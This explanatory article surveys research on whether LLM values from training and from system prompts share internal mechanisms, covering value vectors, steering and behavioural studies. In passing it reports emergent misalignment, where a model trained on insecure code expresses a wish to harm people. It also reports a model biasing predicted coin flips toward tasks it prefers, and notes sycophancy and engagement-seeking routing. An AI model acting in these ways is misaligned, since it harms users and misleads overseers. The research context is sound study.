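# Default and Prompted Values in Large Language Models: Do They Share Internal Mechanisms?

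## What default and prompted values are, and what it would mean to share a mechanism

Large language models are programs that continue text. When companies deploy them as assistants, their advice tends to favour some goals over others, such as success over safety or the reverse. Training produces part of this tendency. Instructions can produce it too, usually through a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before the conversation to set how the model responds. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, have begun to ask whether values from training and values from instructions use the same internal mechanisms.

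If a user asks "How can I increase my salary?" and there is no system prompt, a model might recommend learning skills that employers want, negotiating, seeking promotions and changing jobs if pay has stalled. With a system prompt that says "You value Security", the same model might recommend getting a permanent contract, building some savings and carefully checking a new employer's finances before leaving a steady job. This contrast is hypothetical, but the first answer is based on one that *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives as an example of a response that expresses achievement.

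Value expression is intrinsic, or default, when a value shows in a response without a prompt asking for it. It is prompted when the value shows because an explicit instruction asks for it. The most direct comparison of the two is *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, by Han and colleagues at Seoul National University. According to its lay summary, people often treat training and prompting as interchangeable ways to give a model values, although it is unclear whether they work alike inside the model. Some earlier researchers used system prompts when searching for value-related activity inside models and others did not, and Han and colleagues think this choice has rested largely on intuition.

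The line between the two kinds of expression is blurry, because every response has some context, if only the user's question. In another example from Han and colleagues' data, a user asks how to stop measuring their self-worth by being productive. The model answers that output and busyness do not define their worth, and an automatic classifier marked this answer as not expressing achievement. The model needs no system prompt to answer this way, because the user has almost asked for it. Or suppose the person asking about salary adds that two children depend on the income, that they hate risk, or that they would like the answer a cautious friend would give. Each addition pulls the advice towards security, and at some point the context becomes an instruction. "Intrinsic" therefore means only that the value instruction is absent, while everything else that shapes a response remains.

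The word "intrinsic" can also suggest more than anyone has measured. Han and colleagues introduce intrinsic expression as the product of preference learning, in which developers train a model on judgements about which responses are better. But they record how a model responds to an empty system prompt, and that behaviour also reflects the much larger body of text from which the model first learned. The term does not imply that a model holds values the way a person does, either. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic warn that it may be "fraught" to attribute beliefs, goals or values to a language model itself, but they find it sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, the character whose lines the model writes in a conversation.

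### The ten Schwartz values

Han and colleagues take their list of values from the theory of basic human values, which the social psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992. In this theory, a value is a broad goal that guides a person's attitudes and actions across situations. *Basic Human Values* identifies ten values with different motivations that people in all cultures recognise. Surveys from 82 countries support the theory.

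| Higher-order group | Value | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| | Benevolence | the welfare of people close to oneself |
| Conservation | Conformity | restraint of impulses that would upset others or break social norms |
| | Tradition | respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| | Security | safety and stability in society, in relationships and for oneself |
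| Self-enhancement | Power | status, and control over people and resources |
| | Achievement | personal success through visible competence |
| Self-enhancement and openness to change | Hedonism | pleasure |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | novelty, excitement and challenge |
| | Self-Direction | independent thought and action |

The rows follow the order of a circle, so Self-Direction at the bottom is next to Universalism at the top. Neighbouring values are compatible, so someone who cares about Security will often care about Conformity too. Values on opposite sides of the circle conflict. Schwartz (2022) writes that people everywhere feel a tension between openness to change and conservation, and between self-transcendence and self-enhancement. Among individual values, he mentions conflicts between power and universalism and between tradition and hedonism.

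This structure is more useful than a plain list for studying model internals because it predicts which of the ten values should lie close together and which far apart if a model represents them in some internal space. A match would suggest that the representations carry the meaning of the values. It would not show that the model has human motives, because the model could have learned the pattern from human writing, which already reflects the circle.

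### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models that Han and colleagues examine, the list has 3,584 entries. The vector at each token position then goes through a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to it. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream and its contents at a given point activations. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token. It selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

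Each layer contains two kinds of parts that add to the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. For example, while the model is producing the tenth word of an answer, a head can add information from a word in the system prompt to the current position. The neurons of the layer's multilayer perceptron, or MLP, work on one position at a time. Each neuron has input weights and output weights. How strongly it fires depends on how well the current vector matches its input weights. It then adds its output weights, scaled by that strength, to the residual stream, so it always pushes the stream along the same line.

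Many researchers assume that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. A direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases across all 3,584 numbers. If there is a direction for security, activations should lie further along it when the model writes cautious advice. Han and colleagues compute such a direction, called a value vector, by averaging the activations of responses that express a value and subtracting the average for responses that do not. They do this once for default responses and once for prompted ones, which gives two vectors per value.

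A direction found in this way might correlate with the value without contributing to it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding a scaled copy of the vector to the residual stream while the model generates text, without changing the prompt. If the salary advice becomes more cautious, the direction has a causal effect on the output. This doesn't establish that the model ordinarily uses the direction to produce cautious answers.

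### Three senses of sharing

Default and prompted values could share a mechanism in at least three senses. In geometric sharing, the two value vectors point in similar directions. In component sharing, the same neurons and attention heads produce both vectors. In path sharing, the whole chain of causes from input to output is the same. Researchers measure geometric sharing with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed.

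A high cosine similarity does not show that two conditions share components. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries, and neuron A adds (1, 0) to it, neuron B adds (0, 1) and neuron C adds (1, 1). If A and B fire in default answers and only C fires in prompted ones, both conditions add the same vector, (1, 1). The cosine similarity is 1, but the conditions have no neuron in common. A low similarity does not rule out shared components either. If A and B fire at strengths 3 and 1 in default answers and at 1 and 3 in prompted ones, the vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 3). Their cosine similarity is only 0.6, although the same two neurons produced both.

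Default and prompted values can also share components that are activated through different paths. Suppose neuron C fires in both conditions. It might fire in a default answer because earlier layers have detected a worry about lost income in the user's question, and in a prompted answer because an attention head has carried the word "Security" over from the system prompt. Disabling that head would remove the prompted value but leave the default one. Someone who had looked only at neuron C, or only at the direction it adds to, would not have expected this.

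Some of the geometric similarity between default and prompted value vectors could also come from similar wording, even if the causes of that wording are quite different. Value vectors average activations over the tokens of finished answers, and two answers that both urge caution will share many words. Activations at the word "savings", for example, will be fairly similar whatever led the model to write it.

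Default and prompted values can never share their entire path through a model. A model has the same weights with or without a system prompt, so any difference between the two conditions must come from the instruction's tokens. Only attention heads can move information from those tokens to the answer. A default value doesn't depend on this step, because what training has stored in the weights can act on the user's question directly. The two paths therefore start in different places, and experiments can show how early they join and how much of the remaining route they share.

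### Three hypotheses

The simplest possibility is that default and prompted values share one mechanism, so that the words "You value Security" activate whatever makes some models cautious by default. The persona selection model gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Marks and colleagues argue that a model learns in pre-training to simulate the people and characters in a wide range of documents, because predicting those documents well requires it. They call these simulated characters personas. In their account, post-training, in which developers adjust the model on example conversations, narrows down which sort of persona the Assistant is. The pretrained model contains a range of hypotheses about the Assistant, and each training example acts as evidence about them. When developers train the model to give output y to input x, hypotheses under which the Assistant would say y gain weight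 and competing ones lose it. A range of hypotheses remains after post-training, so the text of a particular conversation can narrow it further.

On this picture, training and prompting both provide evidence about the Assistant's character. A thousand training examples of prudent financial advice are evidence that the Assistant is cautious, and so is a system prompt that describes it that way. Marks and colleagues add that deep learning probably favours reuse, because a network that can already simulate personas can fit the post-training data more easily by adapting that ability than by building a new one, much as evolution reworked one set of forelimb bones for many vertebrates. In the LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, a commenter quotes a similar idea from AI 2027, a scenario about future AI development. In that scenario, a pretrained model has "author simulator" circuitry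 whose inputs a prompt can set, and alignment training hard-codes some of those inputs.

This is a good argument for expecting a lot of overlap, but it doesn't show that there is a single mechanism. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strictest version, that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning a predictive model on evidence, somewhat too strong given the experimental findings. They also discuss the possibility of one persona acting another, which could apply to prompted values. One of Han and colleagues' system prompts opens with "Let's roleplay", and an Assistant playing someone who values security is a different character from an Assistant that values security. If such acting has its own internal signature, prompted and default vectors will differ even though persona simulation produces both.

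It is also hard to say what would count against the persona selection model. The post proposing it cites emergent misalignment as support, in which a model trained to write insecure code can start to express a wish to harm people. Another commenter on LessWrong objected that the opposite result would have fitted equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers with no ill will, so a model that stayed harmless would have looked like a simulated careless programmer. A co-author of the post replied that the training examples look egregious or malicious. He also cited a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and began to answer as if it were the nineteenth century, and the commenter granted that this result would be a stretch to reinterpret. The objection still matters for values, and it is a reason to write down what each hypothesis predicts before looking at the measurements.

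A second possibility is that default and prompted values share a common representation, with a separate part for following instructions. Han and colleagues interpret their results this way. In an appendix, they argue from earlier work that high-level concepts form mainly in pre-training, and that post-training refines them and steers them towards consistent value orientations. Default and prompted expression both have to draw on these concepts. A model can hardly act on "You value Security" without some representation of what security is.

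The appendix suggests two sources for what prompted expression adds. First, post-training from human feedback rewards close adherence to explicit instructions, so a model learns a general tendency to comply, which can include repeating the wording of a request. Second, transformers develop induction heads, which are attention heads that find earlier occurrences of a token and raise the probability of producing it again. If "Security" is in the system prompt, such heads would make that word more likely to appear in the answer. Han and colleagues also propose a component specific to default expression. Pre-training text expresses values in many settings without any instruction, which they think favours more varied phrasing. Alignment training may also encourage variety.

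The appendix explains findings that had already been obtained, and some of its parts connect to the experiments better than others. The copying account is about attention heads, whereas the paper's analysis of components deals with MLP neurons. The argument for the common core also has a gap. A model must understand security to follow the instruction, which shows that both conditions need the concept, but not that this understanding is also what inclines the model to favour security by default. A person can explain a value well without being inclined to act on it, and a network might likewise store the concept and the inclination in different places.

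That gap makes the third hypothesis, largely separate mechanisms, plausible, though the case for it has to be pieced together. Training stores a disposition in the weights, while an instruction acts through the context, and nothing in the architecture forces the two to share a pathway before the final layers. Marks and colleagues, who lean towards reuse, concede that post-trained models also contain representations that did not come from pre-training. They add that interpretability tools may be better at finding the reused ones, which would make reuse look more common than it is. Networks with no pre-training can learn goal-directed behaviour through reinforcement learning, as programs for chess and Go did. Marks and colleagues expect that much heavier post-training would give language models more opportunity to do the same. They also describe an intermediate form, the "router", in which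 post-training builds a simple mechanism for choosing between personas. A router could keep users engaged, for example, without any single persona having that goal.

They also report that when Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the user's side of a conversation, it tends to predict the coin flip result that would lead to a task the Assistant prefers. Its pretrained version does not. A trained preference therefore affects text outside the Assistant's turns, which would be odd if training only changed which character is speaking. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle much. Most of this material also concerns where a model's goals come from, which is only loosely related to the tone of salary advice. For Schwartz values, full separation seems the least likely of the three hypotheses in advance, mainly because both conditions need some of the same concepts.

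The three hypotheses make different predictions about the evidence.

| Hypothesis | Geometry | Steering | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, two triggers | The default and prompted vectors for a value are nearly parallel, apart from estimation noise. | Both vectors have the same kinds of effect. Whatever is left of one after removing its overlap with the other does little. | Training a value into a model moves its activations along the direction that a prompt reveals. |
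| Common value representation plus an instruction-following part | The vectors overlap in part. The difference between them is much the same for every value. | The overlap changes which value the model expresses. The difference changes compliance, even in tasks that have nothing to do with values. | Training moves activations along the overlap, and along the difference only if the training examples reward following instructions. |
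| Largely separate mechanisms | The vectors overlap little more than chance would produce. | Each vector keeps most of its effect after removal of the overlap. | Training moves activations along directions that prompts do not reveal. |

No single column is likely to decide the question. A cosine similarity of 0.5 could come from a common core with additions on either side, or from two noisy estimates of a single mechanism's direction. It could also come from mechanisms that have rather little in common, because the responses share so much wording. Comparing the difference between the two vectors across values is more informative. If prompting adds a general push towards compliance, subtracting the default vector from the prompted one should give roughly the same direction for Security as for Hedonism. Neither noise nor ten separate value mechanisms would be likely to produce that result.

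## Evidence from behaviour: how default and prompted values differ in what models say and do

Most research on values in language models looks only at outputs. Researchers give a model a survey question or a dilemma, with or without an instruction about values, and compare the answers. Such studies can show whether default and prompted values differ, but they are much worse at showing why, because different internal mechanisms can produce the same answers.

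### Questionnaires with and without a value instruction

A model's answers to a values questionnaire can resemble human answers in two ways. The average ranking may be similar, with Benevolence near the top and Power near the bottom. The answers may also relate to one another as human answers do, following Schwartz's circle of compatible and conflicting values. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) tested both with the revised version of Schwartz's survey, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Respondents read 57 short descriptions of people and what matters to them, and rate how similar they are to each person on a six-point scale. The revised version divides Schwartz's ten values into 19 narrower ones.

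Rozen and colleagues gave the survey to GPT-4, Gemini Pro, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models, 300 times with each of five prompts. They repeated everything at a second temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The basic prompt contained only the survey's instructions, so the answers to it are default expression. The other four told the model whom to answer as: a person with a given name, a person with a given age, job and hobby, a persona the model had written earlier, or "a person that is" followed by a description of a value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". This last prompt, which they call a value anchor, is the closest of the four to a system prompt that says "You value Conformity".

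The models' average value rankings were mostly human-like across prompts. For many combinations of model and prompt, they correlated above 0.8 with the ranking from a survey of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups, but the correlation was very low for GPT-4 with the basic prompt.

The prompt mattered more for the correlations between values. For each model and prompt, Rozen and colleagues correlated the scores for every pair of values across the repeated runs. They drew the 19 values as points on a plane, with correlated values close together, and rotated this map to match the human one as well as possible. They measured the remaining misfit as the sum of the squared distances between matching points, so 0 would be a perfect match.

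| Prompt | Misfit to the human map, lowest to highest across models and temperatures |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, job and hobby | 0.15–0.75 |
| Name | 0.12–0.71 |
| Persona written by the model | 0.22–0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10–0.23 |

Prompted values look more coherent than default values partly because of the experiment's design. A correlation between two values depends on their scores varying between runs, and with the basic prompt almost the only thing that varies is the random choice of words. At temperature 0, Gemma 2 27B gave the same score for some values every time, so there was no correlation to compute. Schwartz's circle describes how people differ from one another, and the value anchors supply differences of that kind. One person who filled in the survey 300 times in a week probably wouldn't reproduce the circle either. The same experiment provides better evidence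 against coherent defaults, because models with the basic prompt sometimes answered items about the same value inconsistently.

When Rozen and colleagues averaged the scores with the anchored value at the centre, that value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle almost as high and the values opposite it lowest. The curve was close to a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B. Although the prompt mentioned only one value, the ratings of the other 18 also moved in an orderly way. Rozen and colleagues take this to mean that the models use the instruction as context for answers about many values, and do more than follow it literally. Models given a value instruction therefore draw on some knowledge of how values relate. The experiment offers little evidence on whether default answers draw on the same knowledge, because the default runs varied too little.

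### Stated values and chosen actions

The values a model expresses by default depend on how researchers ask about them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a systematic review of psychological testing of language models, finds that value profiles from questionnaires often differ from those in open-ended interactions. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) examines the narrower question of whether a model's chosen actions match its stated values.

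Shen and colleagues combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as health, work and religion, to make 132 scenarios. For each scenario and each of 56 specific values from Schwartz's work, a language model wrote one action that expresses the value and one that goes against it, which makes 14,784 actions. In the first task, a model stated how far it agreed with a value in a scenario. In the second, it chose between the two actions. They worded each task in eight ways, averaged the responses and reduced them to "agree" or "disagree". Neither task assigned the model a value to hold, so both measure default expression, although the country and topic are part of the context.

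Across seven models, the stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 14 to 19 per cent of the 7,392 cases. The gap looks larger on the study's headline measure, the F1 score, which here reflects how well the two tasks agree on the minority of cases where a model rejects a value. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini, and Shen and colleagues estimate that random answers would score about 0.3. But the share of mismatched cases differed by less than four percentage points between those two models (19.2 and 15.5 per cent). The F1 scores are low largely because models rarely reject a value.

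The mismatches in GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude Sonnet 4 ran mostly in opposite directions. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5-turbo said it disagreed with a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Claude Sonnet 4 endorsed the value and chose the action against it in 903 cases, and did the reverse in 203. If a single quantity determined the answers in both tasks, apart from some random noise, the mismatches would split more evenly. Something specific to each task must be contributing, such as a general willingness to agree with statements or a preference for the action that sounds more reasonable.

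Some of the gap probably comes from the test items. In one example about work in India, a model rejected "Social Power" but chose to make decisions for its team, delegate tasks and hold people to deadlines. Plenty of people who dislike dominance do these things as part of ordinary management. In another, a model endorsed loyalty but chose to publicly criticise members of its religious group when it disagreed with them, rather than give them unwavering support. A loyal person might do the same. Twenty-seven annotators checked a sample of 90 actions and judged 88 per cent correct, so a fair number of wrong labels may remain among all 14,784 actions. The models also chose actions only in text, without carrying them out.

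Even so, if two default measurements of the same value can disagree in one case out of six or seven, a difference between a default questionnaire answer and prompted advice might come entirely from the change of task. A fair comparison of default and prompted values has to keep the task fixed and change only the instruction.

*Values in the Wild* (2025), a study from Anthropic, examines real conversations, which avoid the artificial choice between prepared options. Default values are again hard to identify, though, because users often express their own values first. A model that then expresses the same value may be showing its default, mirroring the user, or both. Telling these apart would require seeing how the model answers the same request without the user's value.

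### What persona prompts change

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) kept the task fixed while changing the instruction, but they studied personality traits rather than Schwartz values. (The first author is not the Han of *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*.) They measured self-reports with two questionnaires, one on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. They measured behaviour with tasks adapted from psychology.

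The persona experiment used two of those tasks and 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the sycophancy task, a model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's contrary opinion. The score records whether the model changes its answer to conform. In the risk task, a model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over when good cards win points and bad ones lose them. In humans, agreeable people tend to conform more and self-regulated people tend to take fewer risks. The experimenters therefore gave models an agreeable persona for the first task and a self-regulated one for the second, each written in three styles, and compared the results with those from default prompts.

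Unusually, their regressions use the scores to predict whether a persona was present, rather than the reverse. A large coefficient means that the score predicts this strongly.

| Persona | Coefficient for the matching self-report | Coefficient for behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 3.6 to 4.4 | −0.05 to 0.32 (sycophancy) |
| Self-regulated | 2.2 to 2.9 | −0.14 to 0.20 (risk-taking) |

The self-report coefficients were statistically significant for all three prompt styles, but none of the risk-taking coefficients was. The sycophancy results were mixed, ranging from no detectable effect to a small but highly significant one, so it would overstate the finding to say that personas change only what models say about themselves. The self-report and behavioural coefficients aren't strictly comparable, because the self-report regressions used six trait scores at once and the behavioural ones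 used a single score. However, that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Even without a trait persona, the models' self-reports barely predicted their behaviour. Only about 24 per cent of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those were in the direction found in humans, when chance would give 50. Persona prompts change self-reports, but the gap between self-reports and behaviour exists with or without them. This counts against reading the persona results as evidence that prompted traits are shallower than default ones.

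The link between report and behaviour may be stronger in larger models. The share of associations that ran in the same direction as in humans was 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3's share was reliably above chance. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Han, Kocielnik and colleagues did not test reasoning models, so the weak link they found could well be specific to that generation.

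Among instruction-tuned models with default prompts, higher self-regulation went with higher openness and agreeableness, much as it does in people. The self-regulated persona also came with higher self-regulation, but with lower openness (coefficients of −2.2 to −2.8) and lower agreeableness (−1.1 to −1.8). It raised conscientiousness even more clearly than self-regulation. This suggests that the prompt does not simply strengthen whatever makes some default answers more self-regulated than others, since the other traits should then have moved the way they do by default.

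This evidence is suggestive but has two weaknesses. First, the regression includes six correlated traits, so a negative coefficient for openness means that openness is low *given the other five scores*, which is compatible with a much smaller drop in openness itself. Second, the prompts consisted of trait keywords, and a list of words about discipline may suggest a stern character as well as high self-regulation. The prompt could then be acting through the same mechanism as the default while specifying a different mixture of traits.

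### Prior, context and reasoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, try to divide value expression into its sources. Their framework has three: a prior, meaning the tendencies that training has stored in the weights, an environment, meaning the context in the prompt, and cognition, meaning the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They write the expressed values as a function of the three and then approximate it by a sum:

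**v** = **v**<sub>P</sub> + Δ**v**<sub>E</sub> + Δ**v**<sub>C</sub> + **ε**

Each term is a list of ten numbers, one for each Schwartz value. **v**<sub>P</sub> is the model's baseline, Δ**v**<sub>E</sub> is the shift due to context, Δ**v**<sub>C</sub> is the shift due to reasoning, and **ε** is the remainder not explained by the other three terms.

To estimate these terms, they put 242 questions from the World Values Survey to 106 models. They embedded each question in 625 backgrounds, which combine four kinds of situational pressure (economic conditions, social norms, risk to the community and position in a hierarchy) at five levels each. They then converted the answers into a score for each value.

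The prior is the model's direct answer to a survey question with an empty system prompt, the same condition that *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* treats as intrinsic. The answer depends on the wording of the question as well as on the weights, although the term "prior" suggests a measurement of the weights alone.

For the environment, they compare the answers under pressure with this baseline. If *p* is the strength of the pressure, from 0 to 1, they fit the size of the shift in each value as

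|*v*(*p*) − *v*<sub>P</sub>| ≈ |χ|*p* − γ*p*²

Here χ is the sensitivity to mild pressure, and γ describes how the effect levels off as pressure grows. Power, Stimulation and Hedonism were the most sensitive values across the four kinds of pressure, while Universalism and Benevolence hardly changed. Social norms affected eight of the ten values significantly, and hierarchy affected six. These backgrounds describe a situation without telling the model what to value, so the environment term covers much more than prompted expression in the strict sense.

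For cognition, they added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt and subtracted the direct answer's score from the reasoned answer's score. The average shifts were small on a scale of about 0 to 1. The largest were +0.056 for Hedonism and +0.047 for Achievement, and Power fell by 0.014.

Zhang and colleagues do not report what percentage of a model's expressed values each part accounts for. With all the parts included, their statistical model explains about 60 per cent of the variation in scores, averaged over the ten values, and up to 73 per cent for Security. Dividing that 60 per cent among the parts would be difficult because they interact, so any percentage would depend on which part one counted first. The contribution of context, for example, depends on whether the model reasons. When models reasoned first, their overall sensitivity to context fell from 1.58 to 1.39, or about 12 per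 cent, but their sensitivity to risk rose by 13 per cent.

The closest figures to shares are shift sizes for two small models, measured on the main data and on a separate safety dataset. The averages in the table below are calculated from the individual figures for the ten values, which are treated as plain shifts, following the definition in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Data | Average shift from prompts | Average shift from reasoning |
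|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | main | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| | separate | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | main | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| | separate | 0.43 | 0.08 |

Prompts have a fairly stable effect. Reasoning has a larger effect than prompts in one model and a smaller effect in the other, and almost no effect in either model on the second dataset. Prompts and reasoning therefore don't seem to contribute in fixed proportions. Training can also shift these scores, sometimes more than a prompt does, but the training figures come from the same two small models.

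The results for individual values raise further doubts. Benevolence was among the most resistant values in the analysis of situational pressure, yet prompts moved it by 0.60 in the Llama model and 0.52 in the Qwen model, more than they moved most other values. The difference might come from the choice of models or the type of prompt.

The scoring scheme is a bigger worry. Zhang and colleagues had five language models decide which Schwartz values each survey question concerns. For a question about how important friends are in one's life, all five chose Stimulation and Conformity. Most readers of Schwartz would expect Benevolence, which concerns the welfare of people close to oneself. A model that calls friends "very important" therefore gets the highest possible score for Stimulation on that item. This may be one reason why Stimulation ranks first among the default values of most of the closed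 models they profile. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* instead reports that models tend to favour Universalism, Benevolence, Conformity and Security by default.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a stable value core, which context and reasoning shift but rarely replace. Their finding that models cluster tightly in value space, mostly outside the range of human national averages, supports the stability of default answers. They introduce the idea of a rigid core with a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had to predict the emoji in a tweet. The models often repeated the same wrong answer, but repeated mistakes about emojis are only weak evidence about values.

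The sum also can't show that the prior and the environment are separate inside the model. Zhang and colleagues define the environment term as the difference between answers with and without context. Any model whose answers depend on context will produce such a difference, even if it uses the same components in both conditions.

### Why the same answers fit different mechanisms

An example shows why this problem affects all output-only studies. Suppose a model must recommend either a cautious or a bold option, and an internal quantity *z* sets the probability of the cautious one through the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). When *z* is 0, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises towards 100 per cent as *z* grows.

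In the first version of the model, a single caution mechanism produces *z*, which is 1 by default and rises to 3 with the instruction "You value Security". In the second version, the default mechanism gives 1 with or without the instruction, and a separate mechanism adds 2 when the instruction is present. Both versions recommend the cautious option 73 per cent of the time by default and 95 per cent when prompted. Varying the strength of the instruction doesn't distinguish them, because the separate mechanism could add the same amount as any increase in the single mechanism.

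The two versions behave differently only when a researcher intervenes inside the model. If the default mechanism is disabled, the first version's rate of recommending caution falls to 50 per cent with or without the instruction, because it has no other source of caution. The second version's rate also falls to 50 per cent by default, but with the instruction it still recommends caution 88 per cent of the time.

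A prompt's effect can level off as the default value gets stronger, whether prompting and training drive the same mechanism or separate ones. A shared mechanism should have less room to respond to a prompt when the default already brings it close to its limit, but separate mechanisms would often give the same result. In the second version, the two mechanisms never interact, yet the instruction raises the probability by 22 percentage points when the default contribution is 1 and by only about 4 when it is 3. The levelling-off that Zhang and colleagues measure with γ could likewise come from shared or separate mechanisms.

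Behaviour can still make some hypotheses a little more likely than others, and the most useful observations concern things that the instruction did not mention. The best behavioural support for a single mechanism with two triggers would be matching side effects. For example, a prompt for Security would change the other nine values in the same proportions in which they differ between models that are more and less cautious by default. Rozen and colleagues' value anchors provide some of this support, because the unnamed values moved in an orderly curve, as the circle predicts. But the corresponding default pattern is missing, and a model could produce the curve by imitating what it has learned about people. A shared source would also become more plausible if a prompt strengthened a value but left the gaps between statement and action in the same countries and topics. Shen and colleagues' scenarios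 would suit this test, though their study includes no value instructions.

The hypothesis of a common representation plus an instruction-following part predicts that prompts will have some effects that are the same for every value. For example, prompted answers might all repeat the instruction's wording more closely, or vary less between attempts. The large effect of persona prompts on self-reports also gives the hypothesis some support. A questionnaire item, unlike a card game, is often close to a paraphrase of the persona, so a model can answer it consistently by matching words. This evidence is weak, because a single mechanism could also influence self-descriptions more than card games.

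If default and prompted values relied on largely separate mechanisms, the default would persist alongside the prompted value and appear in behaviour the instruction doesn't cover. Two results fit this prediction: the agreeable persona left sycophancy close to its default level, and the self-regulated persona disturbed the usual relations between traits. The second is harder for a single mechanism to explain. However, both results concern personality rather than values, and both would also fit a shared representation with a large instruction-following part.

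## Evidence from steering: what each direction causes

Two vectors can point in similar directions without either affecting what a model writes, so Han and colleagues steered models with their value vectors and measured how the answers changed. For each value, they tested the default vector, the prompted vector, and an orthogonalised version of each, made by removing its projection onto the other. If default and prompted values share a single mechanism, the orthogonalised vectors should have little effect on the answers.

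### How the intervention works

At one layer, and at every token position, the intervention changes the activation **a** to

**a**′ = **a** + α**v**

where **v** is a value vector and α is the strength. A strength of 1 moves the activations by the average difference between answers that express the value and answers that do not, and a strength of 4 moves them four times as far.

Han and colleagues chose the layer with the highest average score on the PVQ, Schwartz's values survey, across steering strengths from 1 to 10. Greater strengths raised PVQ scores but damaged the model's general abilities, so they used the highest strength that lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by less than five points. That strength was 4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

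The best layers were near the middle of the network. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, all but one of the chosen layers were between 12 and 15. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026), which also steers Schwartz values, uses layers 9 to 24 of the same model. It excludes the early layers because they contain little information about values, and the last layers because interventions there make the text less fluent.

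This procedure favors the PVQ because the same questionnaire is used both to choose the layer and to report the result. The other tests are fairer in this respect.

### Three tests of value expression

The first test is the PVQ with its six-point rating scale. Han and colleagues also used a free-form version, in which the model answers in its own words and GPT-4o scores the answer from 0 to 10.

For the second test, GPT-4o wrote 3,000 situational dilemmas, and Han and colleagues checked them by hand and discarded 27, leaving 2,973. In one, a team leader must decide whether to ask a team member who is having problems at home to work extra hours before a deadline. GPT-4o-mini compares the steered and unsteered answers and picks the one that expresses the target value more strongly, or declares a tie.

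The third test is Value Portrait, a benchmark of 284 items based on real conversations. Each item pairs a user's question with a possible response, and the model rates how similar that response is to its own thinking.

Both the default and the prompted vectors increased value expression on all three tests, and the prompted vectors had a slightly stronger effect. The table shows the average PVQ gains across the ten values and five languages. The Llama rows are calculated from the separate results for each language.

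| Model and strength | Format | Default | Default, orthogonalised | Prompted | Prompted, orthogonalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 | Questionnaire | +1.74 | +0.47 | +2.21 | +1.62 |
| | Free-form | +0.98 | +0.48 | +1.04 | +0.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 2 | Questionnaire | +1.10 | +0.37 | +1.40 | +1.05 |
| | Free-form | +0.60 | +0.03 | +0.83 | +0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4 | Questionnaire | +0.70 | +0.28 | +0.27 | +1.41 |
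| | Free-form | +0.86 | +0.01 | +0.93 | +0.73 |

Steering changes questionnaire ratings much more than free-form answers, relative to the range of each format's scale. In Qwen2.5-7B, the default vector raises questionnaire ratings by 1.74, about 35 per cent of the range, and the prompted vector raises them by 2.21, about 44 per cent. In free-form answers, both gains are only about 10 per cent of the range.

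Studies of personality traits have found similar gaps. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models did well on a multiple-choice personality questionnaire but less well on open-ended situations and writing style. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), steering along Big Five traits had little visible effect on open-ended text, although the effect may have been too subtle to notice by reading the outputs. The pattern isn't universal, since *GYROval* (2026) cites a study in which cultural effects became stronger once models no longer had to choose from fixed options.

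### Evidence that the vectors carry meaning

Steering could raise scores without changing the model's values, for example by making it repeat a few English words. Han and colleagues tested this by applying vectors extracted from English answers to translated questionnaires. In Qwen2.5-7B, the default vectors raised scores by 1.86 in English, 2.13 in Spanish, 2.05 in French, 1.37 in Chinese and 1.29 in Korean. On the dilemmas, the effects were moderately weaker in other languages than in English. The vectors must therefore contain more than a preference for particular English words, although a preference for words with related meanings in several languages could still be part of the effect.

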